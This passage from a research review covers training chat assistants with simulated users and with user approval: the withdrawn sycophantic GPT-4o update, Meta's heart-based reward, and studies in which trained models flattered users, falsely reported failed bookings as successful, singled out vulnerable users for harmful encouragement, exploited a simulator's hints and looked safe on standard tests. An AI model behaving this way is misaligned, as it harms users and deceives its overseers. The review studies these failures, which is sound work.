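At least 90 people judged each pair, casting at least 450 votes. Suh and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole conversations, because one person's five votes tend to agree. For this kind of writing, people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and training with the basic prompted simulator made no detectable difference to them.

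The study doesn't show that fine-tuning the simulator explains the whole difference, because the fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages while the basic prompted one wrote its own. On WildBench, real openings accounted for about a quarter of the difference for the smaller assistant. A fairer comparison would have used the assistant trained with the personalities, which was the best of the prompted group.

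The voting method could detect better replies, but it gave an assistant little chance to show that it could plan ahead. After the first vote, both assistants continued from the same history, which usually contained some replies from each. Participants therefore compared single replies to a shared prefix, much as in WildBench, except that the judges were people and their own choices had shaped the history. In the cover letter example, a participant who picked the quick draft would continue from there and never see the better letter that the question could have led to. In the CollabLLM study, by contrast, each person worked with one assistant throughout and rated the finished document.

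The log-trained assistant would have suited this format well, and its absence is the largest gap in the evidence. It tied with the fine-tuned simulator's assistant on WildBench, so people might have liked the two about equally, but a WildBench score is clearly no substitute for asking people. The basic prompted simulator's assistant had a win rate against the original of 55.4% on WildBench and 50.6% with people, though the difference could be chance.

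The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate above 50% against both opponents at every turn, and the rate tended to rise as conversations went on. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator stayed around 50% against the original assistant. Each turn had only about 90 votes, so each figure could be off by about 10 points, and the rise is tentative at best. It is consistent with the simulated conversations, where the advantage of training with the fine-tuned simulator also grew.

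People have compared these assistants only on writing, not on code, maths or factual questions. Suh and colleagues chose writing because most people can judge it, unlike Python code, and because requests such as rewriting a personal email would have exposed private information. Writing may also be where a poor simulator does the most harm. In the Fudan experiment, training with a prompted simulator hurt editing but not maths. The Berkeley result is consistent with this, since training with the basic prompted simulator did not improve writing.

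### Reasons and reply length

In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal, natural and attentive to the conversation. It lost votes when they wanted something short or in a strict format, and some found its writing too long or too literary. They said the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator wrote complete, well-structured drafts, but they often called it stiff and complained about its bullet points. The original model was concise and direct, which suited short pieces, but some participants noticed that it lost track of earlier details.

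Participants differed on length. One chose an assistant because its letter was slightly longer, "which is what i was aiming for", while another preferred replies that were "straight to the point" for a short blog post. The win rates in the human study and on WildBench don't adjust for length. Lin and colleagues' pairwise scoring did, by turning a narrow win into a tie if the winning reply was much longer. A cutoff of 500 characters gave the best agreement with human votes. Suh and colleagues' checklist count has no such rule.

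The researchers did use different judge models in training and on WildBench, so an assistant couldn't win just by learning the training judges' particular preferences. This doesn't help with a preference that most judges share. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a preference for longer responses of 17.3% among judge models and 12.9% among people. In medical conversations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling a response's length was associated with a score 0.68 higher after two turns and 1.23 higher after six. If general chat follows the same pattern, length would most distort comparisons of long conversations, where simulator training is supposed to help.

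A longer answer can also score higher because it is better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined six judge models that graded answers against fixed criteria. For any one question, longer answers tended to get higher scores, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one group of answer sheets was 2.3 times as long as another and scored almost the same on average (0.868 against 0.875). Longer answers to a question probably scored higher because they covered more of the criteria, which takes more words.

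WildBench's checklists probably work in a similar way. A longer reply satisfies more items if the extra text includes something on the checklist, which is an improvement for a user who wanted it. But padding doesn't lower the number of items satisfied unless an item limits length, and a person who has to read the reply may judge it less favorably.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the human results. Participants described the basic prompted simulator's assistant as thorough and the original as concise, yet they liked the two equally. If they had simply preferred longer replies, the thorough assistant should have won. There are no such explanations from participants for the log-trained assistant, so longer replies could account for part of its 67.9% win rate against the original model. Length is less likely to have affected its tie with the fine-tuned simulator's assistant, unless one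 of the two gives much longer replies.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulator while keeping the assistant at 3 billion parameters. For the prompted simulator with personalities, they switched to Qwen3, a newer and more capable model family. For the fine-tuned simulator, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Simulator | Size (billion parameters) | Checklist items satisfied by its assistant (%) |
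|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen2.5 | 14 | 57.7 |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 14 | 57.5 |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 32 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 7 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 14 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 32 | 64.8 |

According to the paper, using a larger simulator brought a statistically significant gain when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was only prompted. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest prompted one. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without becoming more like a person. This fits Naous and colleagues' finding that better assistants make worse simulated users.

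Fine-tuned simulators may benefit from size because a larger model learns to predict real users' messages more accurately. Perplexity measures this accuracy. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It fell from 4.85 at 7 billion parameters to 4.22 at 14 billion and 4.01 at 32 billion. The assistants also improved with simulator size, but most of their gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, while most of the drop in perplexity came between 7 and 14 billion. With one run at each size, that mismatch may be chance.

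The assistant trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator satisfied 64.8% of checklist items, compared with 61.0% for the one trained on logs, on a test whose format favours single-turn training. The gap of 3.8 points is well outside the confidence intervals of about 1 point, although those again don't include variation between training runs. This is the study's best evidence that training on simulated rollouts can outperform single-turn training. Suh and colleagues don't report a head-to-head win rate for these two assistants, and no participant used either.

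The study also enlarged the simulator without giving single-turn training more resources. Single-turn training has no simulator to enlarge, but developers could spend the same computation on stronger judges or more replies per prefix, neither of which the study tried.

### Which kinds of realism helped

Suh and colleagues checked which features of a simulator were associated with a better assistant. They had each simulator write the next user message in real WildBench conversations and compared the results with the users' actual messages on nine measures. The fine-tuned simulator's messages were closer to the real ones in meaning, length, punctuation, sentiment and frequency of typing errors. It had no clear advantage in word length, capitalisation or the mix of parts of speech.

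The largest difference was in when conversations ended. The prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned one usually ended it where the real user had. Real WildChat users often leave after one reply. An assistant that trains with a user who never leaves can ask one question too many, or give half an answer and wait for the user to request the rest, and still have another chance to raise its final score.

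Simulators that stopped at the right time, or better matched people's message length or meaning, tended to produce better assistants. There was no such pattern for word length or capitalisation. With so few simulators, though, almost any measure that separates the fine-tuned one from the rest will seem to predict success. Suh and colleagues treat the result as a warning against relying on any single measure.

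Later experiments support the advantage of fine-tuned simulators, but language models or programs judged their results too. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with a 9-billion-parameter simulator that had learned from human conversations. They tested both agents with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with the smaller simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. A Google project, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), used the Berkeley group's WildBench procedure and also got its best assistants from specially trained simulators.

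Variety may be part of the reason. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two versions of one simulated user, one with almost no randomness in its wording and the other with much more. The agent trained with the predictable version earned higher rewards, and sooner, but did worse when other models played the user. It had apparently learned which phrases got that simulator to give extra hints. A simulator fine-tuned on many thousands of people's messages is harder to exploit like this because it has learned from users who write and react in different ways.

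But making a simulated user more difficult is not enough. Bao and colleagues deleted random sentences from a cooperative simulated customer's messages before the agent read them, to imitate people who leave things out. An agent trained on complete messages succeeded in 53.9% of retail tasks when it received everything and in 41.2% when 40% of the sentences were missing. An agent trained on incomplete messages did worse in both cases, succeeding in only 39.2% of tasks with the same share missing. Real users don't omit information at random, and they can usually supply it when an assistant asks.

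## Google: rewards from the simulated user, and the cost of training

In each training run of the Berkeley experiment, Suh and colleagues used four of the eight GPUs (the chips that run such models) for the two judge models, two for the assistant and two for the simulated user. An October 2026 study from Google Research and Georgia Tech, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, removes the judges from training by having the simulated user rate the assistant. Its first author, Tarek Naous, also led the work on UserLM.

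### A private assessment before each message

UserLM predicts only what a user would write next, but people often don't mention what was wrong with a reply. In an example from the Google paper, a user asks for a script that uses a tool called awk, but the assistant uses a different one. The user writes "ok that works" and asks how to run the script every night, without mentioning the change of tool.

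The Google simulator therefore writes an assessment of each reply, which the assistant never sees, and then the user's next message. The assessment has five parts:

- a first-person thought about whether the reply met the user's expectations
- a rating from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (perfect)
- whether the assistant followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
- the user's reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
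- a summary of any critique or praise in two to five words

In the awk example, the rating is 3 and the reaction is neutral. If *c* is the conversation so far, *z* the assessment and *u* the next message, the simulator models

P(*z*, *u* | *c*) = P(*z* | *c*) × P(*u* | *z*, *c*)

The assessment comes first, so the message can depend on it. When the assistant trains with this simulator, the rating becomes its reward.

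Tencent researchers had already used a simulated user's own score as a reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-V3 to play people seeking emotional support and to update an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, then used the final score as the reward. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, but DeepSeek-V3 also played the user and gave the scores in that test. The paper calls these rewards "verifiable", though they still depend on a language model's subjective ratings. Google's simulator instead learns to rate from logged conversations.

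### Assessments written by Gemini

WildChat's users never wrote such assessments, so the Google group had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what each user thought of a reply from the logged conversation, including the user's next message. This produced 238,636 assessments. Gemini labelled 84.6% of the reactions as neutral, 14.2% as critical and 1.3% as praise, close to the proportions the WildReward group found. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to write both the assessment and the user's next message. Unlike Gemini, the simulator has to assess a reply without access to what the user actually wrote next.

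A judge model still strongly influences this method, because Gemini rated the replies in advance. It was instructed to combine the user's message with the "objective quality" of the reply. Most follow-ups were neutral, so most ratings probably rest largely on Gemini's own assessment, which the simulator then learns to reproduce.

The assessments also leave out the last reply in every conversation, since no user message follows it. Most WildChat conversations have only one exchange, so most have no assessment. The simulator therefore gets no examples of how to rate a reply that ended a conversation, whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

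### How well the ratings match people's

The Google group compared the simulator's ratings with those participants gave SimulatorArena's conversations. The simulator rated each reply, and the researchers correlated its average rating for each conversation with the participant's.

| Simulator size (billion parameters) | Writing: prompted | Writing: fine-tuned | Maths: prompted | Maths: fine-tuned | All: prompted | All: fine-tuned |
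|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning helped mainly with writing. Its overall lead was statistically significant for the two smaller simulators but not for the largest. Larger fine-tuned simulators did not match people's ratings better than small ones.

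Correlations of about 0.4 are modest, though no rater could get close to 1 on this test. Dou and colleagues compared 186 pairs of participants who had written about the same topic with the same assistant, and found that 78.5% of the pairs rated the interaction differently and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. They reported much higher correlations for GPT-4o's ratings, but those were for averages over many conversations, which cancel out most of this disagreement.

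Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction may not show whether the assistant did its job. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between language models. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated satisfactory, almost the same as in the whole sample (57.3%). A judge model that was also given the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better. In a larger set of conversations, the agent failed in 40.2% overall, but in only 20.0% of those that this judge approved.

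Google's assessments have the same limitation by design. The instructions restrict them to what a user could notice at a glance, such as format or length, and exclude detailed fact-checking. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but a confident factual error may not lower the assistant's reward. A separate judge might catch some of these errors, depending on its knowledge.

Realistic messages don't guarantee fair ratings either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four published methods they tried for testing simulators detected the favouritism.

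### Training with and without a judge

For the training experiment, the Google group used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the smaller of the two assistants in the Berkeley study. Each conversation began with a real opening message from the later WildChat release and had up to three user messages. The reward was the average rating of the assistant's replies, given either by the simulator or by a separate 14-billion-parameter judge model. All the simulators were 4-billion-parameter Gemma models.

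The table shows the share of WildBench checklist items that each assistant satisfied, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also gives the estimated number of basic arithmetic operations in each training run.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Items satisfied (%) | Operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 28.8 ± 0.2 | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8 ± 0.7 | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator's ratings | 40.5 ± 0.2 | 2.10 |
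| Fine-tuned, messages only | Judge | 40.6 ± 0.2 | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Judge | 41.1 ± 1.0 | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Simulator's ratings | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 2.45 |

Every kind of training raised the score by at least 11 points, while the five trained assistants were within 1.7 points of each other. The order of the five is uncertain, because the figures after ± are standard deviations over three sets of sampled replies and don't include variation between training runs. Gemini also wrote the assessments that the last two simulators learned from, which could favour the assistants trained with those simulators when Gemini grades the test.

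The results do support the claim about cost. With the fine-tuned simulator, dropping the judge cut the number of operations by 55% without lowering the score. The prompted simulator's ratings worked almost as well and needed no fine-tuning or Gemini assessments. This is surprising, because that simulator's ratings of writing conversations barely correlated with people's (0.07). Apparently an assistant can improve a great deal on WildBench even if its reward doesn't closely track users' satisfaction.

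The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of simulator. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the assistants reached only 32.5% with the prompted simulator and 34.8% with the fine-tuned one. The paper concludes that a judge has to be fairly large. But the prompted Gemma simulator was only slightly larger than that judge, and its ratings produced an assistant that scored 40.5%. Gemma may be better at rating replies than the small Qwen model. The experiment didn't include Gemma as a separate judge, which would have tested this.

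### Why the simulator mattered less than at Berkeley

At Google, the gap between the prompted and the fine-tuned simulator was 0.8 points when the judge supplied the reward, or 1.3 with the simulator that also wrote assessments. Suh and colleagues, who started with the same assistant, found a gap of 5.1 points between the closest equivalents, the prompted simulator with real openings and the fine-tuned one.

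The scores aren't comparable, since the same untrained model got 33.5% from Berkeley's judges and 28.8% from Gemini. The improvements are more informative. Training with a fine-tuned simulator added 9.4 points at Berkeley and 11.8 at Google, while a prompted one added 4.3 and 11.0. The prompted simulator helped far more at Google than at Berkeley, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

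| | Berkeley | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator size (billion parameters) | 14 | 4 |
| Maximum user messages per conversation | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum written by the simulator | 4 | 2 |
| Reward | One score for the conversation | Average over replies |
| Judges in training | Two models (32 and 24 billion parameters) | One model (14 billion) |
| Conversations per GRPO group | 5 | 8 |
| Judges on WildBench | Majority vote of three models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

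The most likely explanation is that the Google simulator had less influence on training, which was closer to single-turn training. The simulator wrote at most two messages per conversation. The assistant's first reply answered a real user, and its separate rating made up at least a third of the reward.

Google's use of a small simulator may also have narrowed the gap, by making the fine-tuned version less effective and the prompted version more convincing. At Berkeley, larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants. In the UserLM tests, GPT-4o-mini played a user more convincingly than a larger prompted model did. The prompts differed too. Google mentioned typos and laziness but told the simulator not to overdo them, while Berkeley followed CollabLLM's longer list of behaviours. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

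The Google study did not include a log-trained assistant, so it adds no direct evidence on whether simulated rollouts beat single-turn training. But its simulator could be useful for both methods. It can rate a single reply to a logged prefix without generating another message, which would, with little extra compute, give single-turn training a reward based on users' reactions.

### What a training run costs

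Google's figures cover only the reinforcement learning. They exclude fine-tuning the simulator, which took about 88 GPU-hours for the 12-billion-parameter version and 208 for the largest. They also exclude running Gemini for the assessments and for summaries of users' goals.

At Berkeley, one reinforcement learning run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 600 GPU-hours. It had about 300 steps with 320 conversations each, or about 96,000 simulated conversations in total. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter simulator took another 120 GPU-hours, and the 32-billion-parameter one took 260. Developers only need to fine-tune a simulator once and can then train many assistants with it.

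Simulators that run on a developer's own hardware also avoid per-message fees. In *UserRL* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B as the simulated user because stronger models would have cost too much. Each training step had 1,024 conversations of up to 16 turns, so a step could require as many as 16,384 simulated responses. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally led to higher scores, but GPT-4o also played the user in the test.

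Suh and colleagues don't report the GPU-hours for single-turn training, but their length limits allow a rough comparison. A simulated user's message could have up to 1,024 tokens and an assistant's reply up to 2,048. The ceiling for a conversation with five user messages is therefore

(1,024 + 2,048) × 5 = 15,360 tokens

which is 7.5 times the ceiling for a single reply. When the opening message comes from a log, the simulator writes only four messages, and the ratio falls to 7.

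This overstates how many more tokens simulation needs, because each simulated conversation trains the assistant on five replies. Writing one reply to each of five logged prefixes would take up to 10,240 tokens, so a simulated conversation generates at most 1.5 times as many tokens per reply. But single-turn training rewards each of the five replies separately, while Berkeley's simulated conversations gave one reward for all five.

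The calculation also leaves out the models' input tokens. To reply to the fifth message in a logged conversation, the assistant must process the four earlier exchanges. If those exchanges were as long as Berkeley's limits allowed, the prefix would have 13,312 tokens, over six times as many as the longest possible reply. A model processes input faster than it generates text because it can process many input tokens at once, and it can process the prefix once for all five replies in a GRPO group. In a simulated conversation, both the assistant and the simulator have to process the growing history.

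Token counts also don't reflect the size of the models. Berkeley's simulator was nearly five times as large as its main assistant, so each simulator token took nearly five times as much computation. The judges were larger still, but single-turn training needs them too. Removing the simulator would have freed only two of the eight GPUs, though each training step would also have finished sooner.

### The price of using people instead

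At the $10 per conversation that Suh and colleagues paid their participants, replacing the simulated conversations in one training run with human ones would cost

96,000 × $10 = $960,000

By comparison, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run itself would cost $1,200 and tuning the simulator another $240.

The $10 also paid for a practice session and for comparing replies at every turn. At the prices in Dou and colleagues' study, the total would be between $512,000 and $624,000. None of these totals includes the researchers' time for recruiting people and checking their work.

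Using real people instead of the simulated user would be difficult as well as expensive. The assistant changes after every training step, so the developers would have to collect 300 batches of conversations one after another. Each GRPO group would also need either one person to repeat the same conversation five times, who would remember the earlier attempts, or five different people, whose differences would make the comparison unfair.

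The $960,000 is the cost of replacing the simulator with paid participants. Logged conversations can be collected without paying people. WildChat gave its users free access to a chatbot instead, and a company with a popular assistant collects conversations as people use it. Methods that reuse each batch for many updates also need far fewer new conversations. Meta's IterPO used 1,600 simulated conversations for each negotiation game, and the same number of human conversations would cost $16,000 at Berkeley's rate.

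## The withdrawn GPT-4o update: training on users' approval

Google had to train a simulated user to rate its assistant, but a company with a popular chatbot can collect ratings from real users at almost no cost. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

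### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI published a short explanation straight after the withdrawal and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the longer explanation, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was, or how it turned ratings of old replies into scores for new ones.

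Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests that decided releases measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

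The user trial was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and those ratings had just become part of the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would score well on them whether or not it had become more useful. Suh and colleagues' assistants had the same advantage when they were tested with the same simulated user they had trained with.

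OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

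OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, add an opt-in trial phase, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

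### How much the ratings contributed

Neither account quantifies how much the ratings contributed. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on "short-term feedback". In the second, it is more cautious, writing that each change "may have played a part" and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings were probably one cause among several, but OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without them, so nobody outside the company can say how large a cause they were.

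An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can produce flattery together. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has weight *p* and approval has weight *a*, the candid reply earns more when

8*p* + 5*a* > 6*p* + 9*a*, that is, when *p* > 2*a*

With a primary weight of 0.7 and a ratings weight of 0.3, the candid reply scores higher than the flattering one, 7.1 to 6.9. If another change then lowers the primary weight to 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 5.7 to 5.5. Without the ratings, the candid reply would still have scored higher after that change, 4 to 3.

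### Hearts as a reward at Meta

A Meta experiment includes the comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as a training signal the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

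| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8 |

Users gave the hearts, while a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences scored helpfulness. The method raised hearts by up to 28%, but in the version with that increase, helpfulness fell by 16% and safety scores also fell. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that the method achieved the increase "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

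People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?" Otherwise the main change was a more cheerful tone.

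The reward model's average score predicted users' approval well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But none of those versions had been trained to raise that score. Training that selects replies for their predicted hearts also selects whatever else accompanies hearts in the logs.

### What people approve of

More flattering replies also earn better ratings in controlled conditions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on ratings from the PRISM collection. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a separate profile for each person. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the participants talked with both versions and the original Llama without knowing which was which. On a 0 to 100 scale, they rated the two trained versions 4.3 and 5.8 points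 above the original.

GPT-5.4 scored the replies for several traits on a ten-point scale. Training on ratings had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.63, and specific, concrete content by 0.46. After adjusting for length and the other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. If those links are causal, the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points and the added specificity by about 2.2, so people rewarded the improvement in content about twice as much as the flattery that came with it.

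Using simulated users would not have removed this bias. When GPT-4o played each participant in a parallel experiment, it was more likely to rank a model first if the model was more sycophantic, and the effect was about as strong as in people's rankings.

Other data suggest that people's preference for agreeable replies is weak on average but strong in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used Gemini 3 Flash to grade replies from three collections of human choices. They subtracted the share of comparisons won by the less agreeable reply from the share won by the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of it came from cases where agreeing was right. But when users had made an invalid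 moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the closest to people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because they are ordinary users choosing the answer they like.

Training with judge models can produce the same behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained with judges whose criteria gave those values less weight. The group had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

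Training on users' approval may also amplify sycophancy more than it creates it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares open models after each stage of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and in training to imitate good answers, before any training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement among such studies to measurement. How often a model gives in to a user depends both on how strongly the user's claim sways it and on how firmly it held its answer, and later training changes the second far more. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which the older reward had been restraining a tendency the model already had.

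### Manipulation learned from simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what a model learns when simulated users reward it for pleasing them. They mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, in four settings:

- therapy-like conversations with users who wanted support for a harmful habit
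- bookings that failed because of a technical error the user couldn't see
- advice to users who were unsure about trying something harmful
- political questions that revealed the user's own opinion

In each round of training, the current model talked with simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, then updated the model for the next round. Conversations had only one or two exchanges, so the results don't depend on long simulated conversations.

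The original model behaved acceptably in almost all cases, except for some of its advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful habits, reporting failed bookings as successful, playing down risks and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else good advice. It still did so when those descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

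In a hypothetical example of why such a small minority is enough, vulnerable users give harmful encouragement 9 points and good advice 4, while everyone else gives harmful encouragement 1 and good advice 8.

| What the model does | Average score with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.16 |
| Advises everyone properly | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

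A model that singles out vulnerable users gets the highest average score, but only by a tenth of a point. A developer who watches the average will barely notice, although each vulnerable user's score more than doubles. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests didn't detect the behavior either.

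The researchers tried two remedies. First they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were. Then they had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before each update. That often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed.

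No real users took part, and the researchers had designed the simulated ones to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows only that a model can find the few people who give such ratings, not how many would. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

### When users learn what happened

In the booking setting, the user approved because they couldn't see the failure. Real ratings follow a similar pattern, since users can only mark down harm they have noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify over 500,000 conversations that people had rated on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and in those where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief.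 It was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, and these users often expressed regret. The study is observational, so differences in the users and their requests may explain some of the results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea that collects feedback only after simulating the consequences of the advice. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features of the three televisions on offer. Llama-3.1-70B plays the shopper, decides what to buy and rates the chatbot. A purchase that fails the requirement is worth −1, no purchase is worth 0, and a suitable purchase is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

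Immediate feedback depends on what the shopper believes, and the chatbot influences those beliefs:

immediate value = E[utility | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[utility | what the simulation shows about the purchase]

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot says that the cheapest one does, and the shopper is 95% sure it is telling the truth. A television with 8K would be worth 1 to the shopper and one without it −1, so the shopper expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 and rates the chatbot highly. The purchase is actually worth −1, while an honest answer would lead to no purchase and a value of 0. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the honest answer under immediate feedback, but a lower one under hindsight feedback.

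With PPO and immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value of its advice fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the true value was +0.18. The simulation didn't have to be very good, since the true value was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model predicted the consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in such a simulation are independent of what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

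They also ran a study with 200 people on Prolific, using chatbots based on Llama 3 and trained with DPO. Participants chose what to ask from a short menu, read replies written in advance, made a decision and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
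|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before participants knew the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Thumbs-up ratings collected at that point would not have shown the developers which chatbot was misleading people. Shopping suits the method, though, because a table of product features shows whether the advice was right, and no such table exists for advice about a career or a marriage.

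### Penalising false beliefs over a conversation

Developers can also reward honesty directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had one language model try to persuade another to view a house. The seller knew five facts about the house, and a further model estimated what the buyer believed about them. The measure of deception is

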